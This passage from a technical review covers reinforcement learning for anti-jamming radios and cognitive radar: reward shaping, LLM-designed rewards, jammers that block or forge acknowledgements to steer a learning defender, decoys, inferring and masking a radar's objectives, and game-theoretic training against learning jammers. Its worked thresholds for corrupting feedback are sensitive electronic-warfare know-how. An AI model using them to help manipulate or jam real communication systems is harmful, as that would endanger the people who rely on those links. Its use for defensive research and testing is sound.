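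Authors often use the word "shaping" more loosely. In *A Fast Anti-Jamming Cognitive Radar Deployment Algorithm Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2026) apply it to a penalty for violating constraints combined with an exponential reward. They use this reward to train an agent that positions radars against jammers. The theorem's guarantee applies only if the added terms can be written as a difference of potentials. The team did, however, test the agent on the area its radars covered, which is the mission's objective. The agent achieved coverage comparable to evolutionary search and placed the radars about 7,000 times faster.

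Other bonuses are meant to change the best policy. Examples are the bonus for being hard to track that Wang, Liu and colleagues used in 2020, and an entropy bonus, which rewards random choices. Because these bonuses are part of the goal, they belong in the reward itself and should go through the same checks as the rest of it.

When the jammer learns too, there may be no single best policy to preserve. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the theorem to games in which each player $i$ has its own potential $\Phi_i$. Shaping of this form does not change the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of strategies where no player gains by deviating alone. Any other form may change them in some game. In minimax-Q, shaping with potentials preserves the equilibria because it lowers every entry of the small game in state $s$ by the same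 $\Phi(s)$, which changes the game's value but not the best mix of channels.

The potential must depend only on the state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that the guarantee fails if an added term depends on what the other agents do. Its example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if both cooperated. Replacing each player's reward with the sum of both rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium, but it also changes the game. DARPA wanted such an effect in its Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, where it tied teams' scores to their neighbours' results. In a jamming problem, a bonus for each unit of energy the jammer wastes also changes the game, because it depends on what the jammer does, and it might teach the defender to bait the jammer instead of delivering data.

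The theorem for games also does not establish which equilibrium two learning agents will reach, or whether they will reach one. Shaping is meant to change the path of learning, and when the opponent is also learning, changing that path can change the outcome.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write a reward function from a description of the task, but no published study appears to have done this for anti-jamming. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) separates two approaches. In one, the language model judges the agent's behaviour, and its judgements either serve as the reward or train a second model that supplies the reward. In the other, the language model writes an explicit reward formula. The formula has a clear advantage for jamming problems because the designer can work out its break-even points on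 paper, whereas the only way to test a judge is to check how it ranks particular runs.

The closest work with an adversary comes from computer security. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a simulated network and several attacker and defender "personas" that differ in how they act, and had it design rewards for the defending agents. If this approach were used for anti-jamming, a reward written with one type of jammer in mind could include assumptions about that jammer. For example, a bonus for low power helps only against a jammer that listens.

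*From Ideal Motion to Flight-Executable Communications* (2026) uses a language model to evolve the reward for a group of drones that provide radio coverage together. The reward combines a shared goal, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, with incentives for each drone. The resulting policy achieved a higher data rate than policies trained on rewards from other design methods, and the drones strayed less from their intended positions. Both measures matter independently of the reward, so they are better evidence than a rising reward curve would be. The experiment had no jammer, so it did not test whether an opponent could exploit the evolved reward.

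*Frequency Point Game Environment for UAVs via Expert Knowledge* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in an anti-jamming simulator for drones, but the model plans the opponent's flight paths and has no role in the reward. Language models are useful for writing rewards mainly because they can produce many candidates. A designer can ask for twenty and check how silence, constant low power and random hopping score under each one before training any agents.

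## Reward signals that the opponent can hide or fake

A simulator can calculate any reward exactly because the program tracks every transmission and loss. Real radios and jammers have only what their own antennas pick up. In *QoS and Jamming-Aware Wireless Networking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a jamming node earns a reward equal to the share of enemy receivers it jams. A real jammer could not measure that share, since enemy receivers don't report to it.

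The defender knows more than the jammer, but it often can't tell why it lost a packet. *Timely NextG Communications with Decoy Assistance against Deep Learning-based Jamming* (Costa and Sagduyu, 2024) gives formulas that show how easily a defender can mistake fading for jamming. Suppose the signal is on average ten times as strong as the noise, a slot fails when the SINR drops below 1, and both signal and jamming fade at random. Then 9.5% of unjammed slots fail. If the jamming arrives with the same average power as the signal, 54.8% of jammed slots fail. If the jammer hits one slot in ten, only 39% of the failed slots were jammed (own calculation). A defender that blames jamming for every failure is therefore wrong three times in five, and may leave a channel that isn't being jammed.

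### What stands in for the missing reward

Both sides therefore learn from substitutes:

| Signal | What it measures | How late it arrives | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheard acknowledgements | Whether the receiver reported a packet as decoded | After the packet, often in the next slot or frame | The defender |
| Changes in a radar's operating mode | How the radar reacted, which is only indirect evidence of damage | After the radar has reacted | The radar |
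| Received power | Whether someone is transmitting, and how strongly | Almost at once | Whoever is transmitting |
| A jamming detector's output | Whether the received signal looks like jamming | After the detector has processed the slot or pulse | Partly the jammer, partly other users of the band |

Using a radar's mode changes as a reward is a form of battle damage assessment, the military term for working out what an attack achieved. Haigh puts this assessment inside the learning loop, where the system compares the effects it expected with those it observes and updates its expectations. A radar's return from tracking to searching might mean that jamming made it lose its target, but the target may also have flown out of range, or the radar may have changed mode to mislead the jammer.

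A jamming detector has a different weakness, which is false alarms. In use, the radar of Wang, Han and colleagues would need a classifier to decide whether each pulse earns the reward of 30 or the penalty of 100. Suppose one channel has no jamming, but other traffic sets off a false alarm on 20% of pulses. Its average reward is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. A second channel has no false alarms, but a jammer hits 10% of pulses and the detector catches them all. Its average reward is 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 17, so the agent prefers the jammed channel (own calculation). Because the agent has learned to avoid alarms, a jammer that can easily set them off can influence which channel it chooses.

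### A jammer that listens for acknowledgements

In many radio links, the receiver answers each packet with an ACK if it decoded the packet or a NACK if it did not. In *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, a learning jammer intercepts these replies and receives a reward of +1 for a NACK and −1 for an ACK. It attacks three adjacent channels out of ten, while a second jammer sweeps the band. The defender's reward is the lowest SINR during each 10-millisecond hop. The defender's agent is at the receiver and can measure SINR directly, so the reward does not have to be transmitted over the air, although the agent's channel choice does.

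The study assumes, as a worst case, that the jammer judges its own success accurately. The defender's throughput is about 70% of the maximum when the jammer updates its policy as often as the defender does, and about 95% when the jammer's policy is frozen. A frozen jammer doesn't use acknowledgements, so the 25-point difference is a rough estimate of how much acknowledgements help a jammer that keeps learning.

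It probably overstates the benefit of hiding acknowledgements. Instead of keeping a predictable policy, a jammer without feedback could pick at random among four groups of three adjacent channels that together cover the band. This would hit every channel at least a quarter of the time and limit any defender to a 75% success rate, even without the sweeping jammer (own calculation). Hiding the acknowledgements makes it harder for the jammer to exploit the defender's habits, but the jammer can still choose channels at random.

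Encryption hides whether a reply is an ACK or a NACK, but not the reply itself. *Linear Jamming Bandits* (Schutz, Jakubisin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three outcomes on a 5G link. The receiver may decode the data and send an ACK, fail to decode it and send a NACK, or miss the control message that announces the data and send nothing. Silence is therefore evidence of heavy interference, even when replies are encrypted. To prevent silence from revealing this, the receiver would have to send replies of equal length and power on a fixed schedule, because it doesn't know a reply is due if it misses the control message. A retransmission can also reveal a failure.

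A delay is less of an obstacle if the agent knows about it. In *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming* (2026), the jammer's feedback on each frame arrives one frame late, so the jammer waits for it before making the Q-learning update. But if an agent alternates between a clear channel and a jammed one without knowing that its rewards arrive one slot late, it credits each channel with the other's result and learns to prefer the jammed one. A long delay also hurts when the opponent changes quickly, because the feedback is then out of date.

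Schutz and colleagues tested false feedback by simulating a jammer that misread 5%, 10% or 15% of the ACKs and NACKs on a 5G-like link. They compared the jammer's estimate of the share of failed blocks it had caused with the true share. At the higher of two jamming powers, the errors hardly changed the jammer's real performance, but it underestimated that performance. At the lower power, it greatly overestimated its performance, and as the error rate rose, the overestimate grew while its real performance fell.

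Simple arithmetic explains both results. If the true failure rate is $p$ and a share $f$ of reports flip, the observed rate is

$$q=p(1-f)+(1-p)f$$

With $f=0.1$, a true failure rate of 10% appears as 18%, and a true rate of 90% appears as 82% (own calculation). Random errors shift every estimate towards 50%. An agent that knows $f$ can recover the true rate $p$ from the observed rate $q$ using $p=(q-f)/(1-2f)$, but an opponent that falsifies reports won't disclose $f$ or keep it constant.

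### How much false feedback reverses a choice

Suppose a defender chooses between channel A, which delivers 80% of packets, and channel B, which delivers 60%. It learns only from acknowledgements. How many of them have to be wrong before it prefers B? That depends heavily on which ones are wrong (own calculation):

| What goes wrong | A's apparent success rate | B's apparent success rate | B looks better when |
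|---|---|---|---|
| A share $f$ of all reports flips | $0.8-0.6f$ | $0.6-0.2f$ | $f>1/2$ |
| A share $f$ of A's reports flips | $0.8-0.6f$ | $0.6$ | $f>1/3$ |
| A share $f$ of A's ACKs goes missing and counts as failures | $0.8-0.8f$ | $0.6$ | $f>1/4$ |
| A share $f$ of A's ACKs becomes NACKs, and the same share of B's NACKs becomes ACKs | $0.8-0.8f$ | $0.6+0.4f$ | $f>1/6$ |

Evenly spread errors don't change the ranking of the channels as long as fewer than half of all reports are wrong. But they slow learning, because if a fraction $f$ of reports is wrong, the apparent difference between the channels shrinks from 0.2 to $0.2(1-2f)$. The number of trials needed to detect that difference grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2f)^2$, which is 1.6 at 10% errors and 25 at 40%.

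The third row shows the most realistic threat to a well-designed link. Authentication, which lets the transmitter check that a reply came from its receiver, stops a jammer from forging ACKs but not from blocking them. Blocking just over a quarter of A's ACKs is enough to make the defender switch to the worse channel.

The defender can raise that threshold by comparing only the ACKs and NACKs that arrive, instead of counting a missing reply as a failure. The jammer then has to block more than 62.5% of A's ACKs to reverse the ranking. This works only if the receiver sends a NACK for every packet it fails to decode, and if the jammer doesn't block enough NACKs on channel B to make B look better than A.

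Forged reports are especially effective for an action the agent rarely tries. If the defender prefers A but picks between A and B at random in 10% of slots, it uses B in only 5% of all slots. A jammer could make B appear to match A by forging ACKs for just over half of B's failures, which would alter about 1% of all reports. Once the defender had switched to B, the jammer would have to forge ACKs in about a fifth of all slots to keep it there.

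### Luring the jammer to a decoy

The defender can also manipulate the signals that guide the jammer. *Reinforcement Learning for Deceiving Reactive Jammers in Wireless Networks* (Pourranjbar, Kaddoum and colleagues, 2021) studies a reactive jammer that senses every channel and attacks the strongest. Each user splits its power between a channel that carries data and a shared "victim channel" used only to attract the jammer. The jammer uses signal strength as a proxy for importance, so users can draw its attack to the victim channel by making that channel the strongest.

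If the jammer hears all channels equally well, a single user has to spend half its power on the decoy. Several users can share the cost. Pourranjbar and colleagues assume that the users' decoy signals arrive at the jammer in phase, so their amplitudes add up, and $N$ users with total power $P$ each need to spend only

$$d=\frac{P}{N^2+1}$$

This is a fifth of each user's power for two users and a tenth for three. Without phase alignment, the signals' powers would simply add, and the amount would be $P/(N+1)$, or a third and a quarter (own calculation). Much of the power saving therefore depends on aligning the signals precisely at a jammer whose position the users don't know. The paper proposes that they do this using the phase of the jamming they receive.

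When channels fade differently, a single user needs less power for the decoy because it can place the decoy on the channel the jammer receives most strongly. The decoy's average share of the power was highest, at 35%, for one user with four channels. In simulation, that user kept about 60% of the signal power it would have delivered on its best channel with no jammer present. Two users with six channels kept over 80%. The jammer still hit the real channels while the users were learning, and even the faster of the two learning methods took about 20,000 slots to get within 5% of the optimum in a three-user test.

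The users' reward includes a penalty whenever the jammer ignores the decoy, which gives the jammer some control over what they learn. The simulated jammer follows a fixed rule and doesn't use this control. A cleverer jammer could attack the decoy while the users were training and ignore it later. A jammer that listened for acknowledgements might also notice that attacking the decoy never causes a NACK, so a convincing decoy would need fake replies as well as fake data.

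This was an early study of steering a jammer through its feedback, but *DeepFake* (2020) came before it. In that paper, a transmitter learns to deceive a reactive jammer into attacking, then harvests energy from the jamming signal, reflects it to carry data, or transmits at an adapted rate. Pourranjbar and two colleagues published a sequel in 2022 on jammers that attack one tone or several at once. In 2024, Zhang and Wu analysed fake transmissions as a game between the user and an intelligent reactive jammer, and derived its equilibrium.

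Costa and Sagduyu tested decoys against a jammer that detects signals with a neural network and has limited average power. Their decoy makes the jammer spread its power over more slots, so the gains are smaller. Using the decoy in every idle slot cut the jamming power by about 4%, or by more than 7% when real messages were rare. The peak age of information (how old the receiver's latest update gets before a new one arrives) fell by more than 11% when the transmitter used a fifth of the slots. These results assume the jammer receives the decoy twice as strongly as the real signal. Costa and Sagduyu add that a jammer built to tell decoys from real signals might force the defender to randomise its decoys or imitate real signals more closely.

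### Inferring a radar's objective, and hiding it

A radar's mode changes are a much better reward signal for a jammer that knows what the radar is trying to achieve. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2019) asked how an observer could infer that goal from the emissions of a cognitive radar, which adapts its transmissions to what it senses. Inferring the reward behind such behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

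The method comes from economics, where prices and purchases can reveal whether a shopper has consistent preferences. Krishnamurthy (2025) explains how it applies to radar in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. The target's manoeuvres act as prices, because they change how hard it is for the radar to measure each part of the target's motion precisely, and the precision the radar chooses acts as its purchase.

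Suppose a radar divides a budget of 10 between two kinds of precision, $x$ and $y$, to maximise $\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y}$. When each unit of $x$ uses 1 of the budget and each unit of $y$ uses 2, the radar chooses (6.67, 1.67). If the target manoeuvres so that these rates swap, the radar chooses (1.67, 6.67). The second choice would have used 15 at the first rates, which exceeds the budget, so the two choices are consistent with a single objective. If the radar had instead chosen (2, 4) and then (4, 2), each choice would have used only 8 at the other's rates. An objective that rewards extra precision would have to rank each choice above the other, which is impossible.

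Afriat's theorem extends this test to any number of probes. Write $\alpha_k$ for the prices in probe $k$ and $\beta_k$ for the radar's response. The choices are consistent with maximising some utility exactly when there are numbers $\phi_k$ and $\lambda_k>0$ such that, for every pair of probes $k$ and $s$,

$$\phi_s-\phi_k-\lambda_k\,\alpha_k\cdot(\beta_s-\beta_k)\le 0$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the utility of response $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is the value of a little extra budget. Linear programming can solve these inequalities, and any solution gives a utility function that explains all the observed choices. There are always many such functions, since doubling a utility, for example, changes no choice. Krishnamurthy therefore argues that the observer should use the whole set to predict the radar's future responses.

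Other studies infer objectives in harder settings. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a target learns a radar's reward function during the encounter. The study directly tests whether the learned reward is good enough to predict the radar's behaviour by having the radar act on it in place of its own. *Deep multi-intentional inverse reinforcement learning for cognitive multi-function radar inverse cognition* (2024) estimates several reward functions for one radar, since a radar that both searches and tracks may have more than one objective.

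A radar can resist this kind of inference by deliberately choosing slightly worse responses. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, measure how far the radar's true utility is from failing Afriat's test. This distance is the margin, and a large margin makes the true utility stand out as a good explanation. The radar then looks for the responses that lose the least performance while shrinking the margin to at most $1-\eta$ times its original size. (One passage of the paper reverses the scale, but the formula and the figures make $\eta=1$ full masking.)

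In the two-price example, a radar that always bought 3.33 of each kind would reveal no preference between them. The margin would be zero, and the radar would lose only 5.7% of its utility (own calculation). Pattanayak and colleagues also found, in simulations with 50 probes, that small sacrifices confused the observer considerably. The sacrifice needed varied with the objective, and one utility function required about a tenth of the deviation that another did. When the observer's measurements are noisy and the radar's only objective is to hide, its best response is constant, so it stops adapting.

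The main weakness is that the adversary in this study doesn't know about the masking. An adversary that knew could look for objectives that include hiding, and the paper leaves that game to future work. Later studies vary what the observer gets wrong. *Fisher Information Approach for Masking the Sensing Plan* (2024) hides a radar's sensing plan, and *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a form of deception that leaves the observer unable to decide between two objectives.

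### Training and testing with bad feedback

A learning defender should face corrupted feedback in simulation before deployment. The simulator should lose, flip and delay acknowledgements at separately adjustable rates, because the effects differ greatly. It should also concentrate the errors on the best action, as an intelligent jammer would. The two-channel defender would easily pass a test that flips 15% of all reports at random, but it would fail if the jammer blocked 30% of the acknowledgements on its better channel.

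Both training and evaluation should include corrupted reward signals. A policy that stays fixed after training no longer uses its reward, so false rewards can't change it in the field. But some policies also take feedback as an input. For example, a false jamming report would immediately mislead the power-control agent of Sagduyu and colleagues. Attacks on a trained policy's inputs need separate tests. For systems that keep learning, Haigh argues that testers must validate the learning process and not just the current model.

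The final score has to come from a measurement the opponent can't interfere with. In a simulator, that measurement is the true amount of data delivered, which the program should record but never show to the agent. In a radio trial, the transmitter can send data the testers already know, and the receiver can store what it decodes. The testers can then compare the two after the run without using the radio link. They should report this true delivery rate next to the rate the agent estimated during the run, as Schutz and colleagues did for their jammer. If the agent's estimate stays high while true delivery falls, the feedback is misleading, and more training on it won't help.

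Random hopping is a useful comparison because it uses no feedback, so corrupting the feedback can't make it worse. Testers can raise the share of blocked acknowledgements until the learned policy delivers less data than random hopping. A radio that counts its missing acknowledgements can then switch to random hopping before their share reaches that level.

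## Choosing the opponents to train against

Even an accurate reward measures success against one particular jammer, and in a simulator the designer has to write that jammer too. The choice of jammer determines the kind of problem the agent learns to solve.

### From a fixed jammer to a learning one

| Jammer | What it does | Problem it sets the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Picks channels with the same odds in every slot | Bandit |
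| Scripted | Follows a pattern, such as a sweep, whatever the defender does | Contextual bandit |
| Reacting | Responds to the defender's last move | Markov decision process |
| Best-responding | Does the most harm it can to the defender's current policy | Worst-case optimisation |
| Learning | Improves while the defender improves | Markov game |

In a bandit problem, the agent chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards and only has to find the best one. In a contextual bandit, the agent first sees something that helps it predict the rewards, such as where the sweep was a moment ago. In a Markov decision process, the action also affects the next state, so an action that earns a high reward now can lead to lower rewards later. In a Markov game, the next state depends on the actions of several players, each with its own goal.

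Planning only becomes necessary once the jammer reacts. The long-run reward of an action has two parts:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]$$

The first is the expected reward in this slot, and the second is the discounted value of the state that follows. If the jammer ignores the defender, and the state describes only the jammer, the second part is the same for every action. The best action is then simply the one with the highest immediate reward. (The defender's own equipment can bring planning back, for instance if hopping is costly or a battery runs down.)

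Xiao and colleagues write that the next state in their model does not depend on the previous state or action. If so, their agent could gain nothing from planning, although they trained it with a discount factor of up to 0.7. In one simulation with 96 channels, a random jammer and a sweeping jammer, their fastest DQN earned 71.7% more utility than a benchmark that only tracked each action's average utility. In such a model, this advantage comes from learning faster or predicting immediate rewards better.

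A designer can check for this by retraining with $\gamma=0$. If the score doesn't fall, the training jammer didn't require planning, and the policy has probably learned nothing about jammers that respond. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* uses a discount factor of only 0.1, even against a learning jammer, so a reward two hops ahead counts for 1% of an immediate one.

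The jammer in a "Markov game" may not respond to what the users do. The review *Game-theoretic Learning Anti-jamming Approaches in Wireless Networks* (2022) describes a Markov game in which several users learn to avoid both jamming and each other. The algorithm achieved a higher average rate than independent Q-learning and random selection under sweep jamming, which follows a fixed pattern.

### Two channels, four policies

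Suppose channel A carries 3 units of data per slot and channel B carries 1, and jamming reduces either to 0. The jammer picks one channel per slot without seeing the defender's choice. If the defender uses A with probability $p$, it averages $1-p$ units per slot when the jammer targets A and $3p$ when the jammer targets B. The lower of these two averages is highest when they are equal, at $p=1/4$. At equilibrium, the defender therefore uses the better channel only a quarter of the time and is guaranteed an average of 0.75. The jammer can limit any defender to that average by jamming A with probability $3/4$ in each slot.

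If the defender trains against a jammer that jams each of the two channels half the time, A earns 1.5 on average and B earns 0.5, so any sound learning algorithm ends up always using A. The defender's training score is then twice the game value, but a best-responding jammer always jams A and reduces the score to 0.

A "follower", which jams whichever channel the defender used in the last slot, teaches a different lesson. The best answer is to alternate, which earns 3 and 1 in turn. These are the average scores of four policies against three jammers (own calculation):

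| Defender's policy | Even random jammer | Follower | Best-responding jammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Pick A or B evenly at random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium (A a quarter of the time) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first two policies correctly solve the problems their designers set. More training or a larger network would not make them safer, because their training never penalizes predictable choices. The equilibrium policy scores lowest in the first column, so a designer who tested only against the even jammer would reject it.

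### How the training methods work

Minimax-Q searches for the mix of channels with the highest worst-case return. After each slot, it moves the estimate $Q(s,a,o)$ for the two channels just picked towards $r+\gamma V(s')$, then solves for the mix again. In the two-channel game, the four estimates approach 0, 3, 1 and 0, and the solution is to use channel A a quarter of the time. The estimates converge to the true game values under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

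This guarantee requires a larger table. With ten channels and a jammer that attacks three adjacent ones, the table needs 80 entries per state, compared with 10 for ordinary Q-learning (own calculation). The defender also has to know what the jammer did, which *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* considers generally impractical. The resulting policy still earns only 0.75 against the even jammer.

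Self-play between independent learners is simpler, because each side runs an ordinary algorithm and treats the other as part of its environment. In the two-channel game, the learners can cycle. The defender settles on A, the jammer learns to jam A, the defender moves to B, and the jammer follows, which frees A again. If the four stages last equally long, the defender earns 3, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 1. This average is above the game value, but whenever training stops, the defender's policy always uses one channel, so a best-responding jammer can reduce its reward to 0 (own calculation).

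*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) explains that some methods based on action values cannot represent a random policy. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can represent one, but in plain self-play they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically. The arms race that Im and Lee analysed settles only because they assume the defender never learns the order of the jammer's sweep.

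Fictitious play stops the chase by having each side play, in every round, its best response to the average of the other's past strategies. The defender uses A as long as the jammer has spent less than three quarters of past slots on A, and the jammer attacks A as long as the defender has spent more than one quarter of them there. These thresholds are the equilibrium shares, so whenever one side overshoots, the other's response pushes it back, and the averages approach the equilibrium.

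The exploitability of the average strategy falls to zero in the long run, but this may take many rounds, and with deep networks each round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. The designer must also deploy the average, because each best response uses only one channel. Rudolph and colleagues describe playing the average by drawing one of the past policies at random at the start of each game and following it to the end. If the training game was one slot long, the radio has to draw again in every slot, because keeping one draw for a whole mission would give the jammer time to recognise it.

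Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates this with two networks per player. One learns a best response with a DQN, and the other learns to imitate the player's past best responses, which gives the average. Both train continuously, which avoids solving a separate problem in each round, but the convergence proof no longer strictly applies. *Enhanced Radar Anti-Jamming With Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adopted NFSP because most deep-learning methods for radar ignore the jammer's ability to learn.

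Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), keep a growing population of policies for each side. As *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) sets out, the method repeats three steps:

1. Play every defender policy against every jammer policy and record the average results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a game and find a mixture for each side, usually the equilibrium.
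3. Train a new policy for each side against the other's mixture, and add it to the population.

In the two-channel game, each side starts with one policy, which picks either channel with equal probability. The first round adds "always A" for the defender and "always jam A" for the jammer. In the resulting table, the jammer always does better by jamming A, and the defender's best response is its original random policy. The second round therefore adds "always B" for the defender. The table now contains every policy needed for the equilibrium, and solving it gives exactly 0.75 (own calculation).

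PSRO reduces to alternating best responses, which can cycle, if step 2 puts all the weight on the newest policy. Equal weights on all policies give a form of fictitious play. With equilibrium weights, PSRO converges to an equilibrium if the table's solution and the best responses are exact, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In practice, a DQN or similar method only approximates the best response. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) warns that this nested training needs a lot of data and may not find a good response in complex tasks. The table also grows as policies are added, and ten policies per side make 100 pairings to simulate.

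The extra machinery may not be worth its cost. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms on five board and dice games with hidden information, in 7,000 training runs. They calculated each policy's exact exploitability, and NFSP and PSRO failed to beat well-tuned policy-gradient methods such as PPO. What seems to make the difference is a bonus for randomness combined with small updates. In one of the methods they tested, magnetic mirror descent, the update is

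$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of an action, and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference $\rho$, such as uniform random choice, and the third keeps it near the current policy $\pi_t$. The pull towards $\rho$ dampens the cycling but also changes the policy that training settles on. With $\alpha=0.5$ for both sides and a uniform reference, the two-channel defender would settle on using A 42% of the time, which guarantees 0.58. With $\alpha=0.1$ it would use A 28% of the time and guarantee 0.72 (own calculation).

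Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, for 10 million steps each. None of the games involved jamming, though the paper lists radar anti-jamming among the fields that might benefit from simpler methods. A designer could reasonably start with regularised PPO in self-play and turn to PSRO if the resulting policy is still exploitable.

Leader-follower training, also called Stackelberg training, assumes that the defender (the leader) commits to a policy and the jammer (the follower) responds to it. An outer loop proposes a defender policy, and an inner loop trains the jammer until it has a best response. *Oracles & Followers* (2022) gives the defender no reward while the jammer is still learning, so only the defender's results against the finished response count. The pair is in Stackelberg equilibrium if the jammer finds its best response and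 the defender finds the best policy given those responses. The main drawback is that every new defender policy needs a newly trained jammer.

Such training requires specifying exactly what the jammer observes. If the jammer sees the chosen channel before the transmission, the two-channel defender always gets 0. If the jammer knows only the probabilities, the defender can still guarantee 0.75.

Committing to a strategy in advance can help the defender when jamming carries a penalty. Suppose the jammer gains 1 for each unit of data it destroys and loses 1 for each slot it jams. If the defender commits to using A slightly less than a third of the time, the jammer would lose more than it gains by jamming either channel, so it stays silent and the defender earns about 1.67. If both sides choose simultaneously, the defender earns only 1 in equilibrium, because it would use A more often against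 a silent jammer, which would make jamming worthwhile again (own calculation).

A formula for the jammer's best response can sometimes replace the inner loop. *Active RIS-Aided Anti-Jamming Wireless Communications* (2025) studies a link that uses a panel of small elements to redirect and amplify signals. It derives the jammer's best beam direction and power for any defender strategy, and because that response is unique, an equilibrium exists. *Uncertainty-Aware Jamming Mitigation with Active RIS* (2026) gives the jammer perfect information while the defender plans under uncertainty. The jammer in that game is rewarded for lowering the SINR and penalised for using power, so a jammer with other goals could respond differently.

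### What published policies trained against

*Counterfactual Regret Minimization for Anti-jamming Game of Frequency Agile Radar* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2022) models a contest lasting four radar pulses. Each pulse has three parts, and the radar chooses one of three frequencies for each part. The jammer can attack one frequency, spread its power over the whole band, or listen to the first part of the pulse and then jam its frequency. The frequencies are even more unequal than channels A and B, since the target reflects 15 times as strongly on the first as on the third. The game has about 332 million possible endings (own calculation).

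The paper's method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), adds up each action's regret, which is how much better it would have done than the current mix of actions. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. Deep CFR estimates these totals with neural networks. When both sides used the same algorithm, deep CFR's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's or a DQN's, and the DQN didn't always converge. Exploitability measures results against a best response, so this experiment did test the policies against an opponent they had not trained against.

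Li and colleagues also trained each algorithm for 500,000 episodes against four restricted opponents. The scores are the radar's probability of detecting its target, so a learning jammer wants a low number and a learning radar a high one:

| Learner and opponent | Goal | Deep CFR | DQN | NFSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer, against a radar that keeps one frequency per pulse | Low | 0.783 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
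| Jammer, against a radar that never repeats a frequency within a pulse | Low | 0.885 | 0.679 | 0.907 |
| Radar, against a jammer limited to two single frequencies | High | 0.938 | 0.956 | 0.934 |
| Radar, against a jammer that always copies the first part of the pulse | High | 0.961 | 0.887 | 0.961 |

Here each learner faced only the opponent it had trained with. A best response would match or beat every other score in its row, so the DQN, which is trained to find a best response, failed to find one in at least two of the four cases. A designer who gives up the equilibrium's guarantee to exploit a weak opponent should therefore check that the learner does exploit it.

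*Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* directly compares exploiting the opponent with equilibrium play. Against a fixed jamming pattern alone, pseudo-random hopping achieved about 65% of maximum throughput, an ordinary DQN 97%, and the paper's method nearly 100%. Against a learning jammer and a sweeping jammer together, the paper's method achieved about 10% more throughput than both an ordinary DQN and an equilibrium strategy trained with a neural version of minimax-Q. The paper's curves are averages of five trials.

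In that comparison, the learning jammer updated its policy only a tenth as often as the defender. The paper reports that its method also performed much better than the equilibrium strategy when both sides updated equally often. But the defender was always learning alongside the jammer it faced, and its policy was never frozen and tested against a new jammer. A test like this shows how much performance the equilibrium strategy sacrifices against one jammer, but it doesn't measure the protection that strategy offers against all the others.

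*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (Abdolkhani and Hamouda, 2025) trains a battery-powered device and a jammer together over 2,500 episodes. The device decides whether to send data or harvest energy, then picks one of five channels and a power level. The jammer's reward is the negative of the device's data rate. By the end, only about 2.5% of the device's transmissions were on the jammer's channel.

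The 2.5% hit rate is less impressive when compared with the guessing game. A jammer that picked one of five channels evenly at random would hit 20% of transmissions from any defender that couldn't see it coming. Early in training, when the device was acting at random, the hit rate was close to 100%, although a jammer choosing blindly could average no more than 20% against random choices (own calculation). So at least one side seems to have more information than it would in the guessing game. The device's state includes an indicator of the jammer's activity, and the rules require the device to harvest during an attack, so the 2.5% may mostly measure how well the device follows this indicator. Abdolkhani and Hamouda also ran their agent against a random jammer, a different but easier opponent, and the agent achieved a higher data rate.

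In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) train up to ten transmitter-receiver pairs at once. Their jammer reacts to the transmitters by fixed rules and, like the one in Sagduyu and colleagues' study, has a high and a low detection threshold. The power it senses determines the probability that it stays on its channel or moves to the next in a fixed order. The swarm's choices therefore affect where the jammer goes, which gives the transmitters a reason to plan ahead.

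The training algorithm, QMIX, gives each transmitter its own DQN, which takes as input only local measurements and the transmitter's last action and reward. During training, a second network combines the DQNs' value estimates into one for the whole team, and it also uses the jammer's state. The team estimate never falls when an individual estimate rises, so it is highest when each transmitter picks the action with its own highest estimate. The radios therefore don't need the second network after training.

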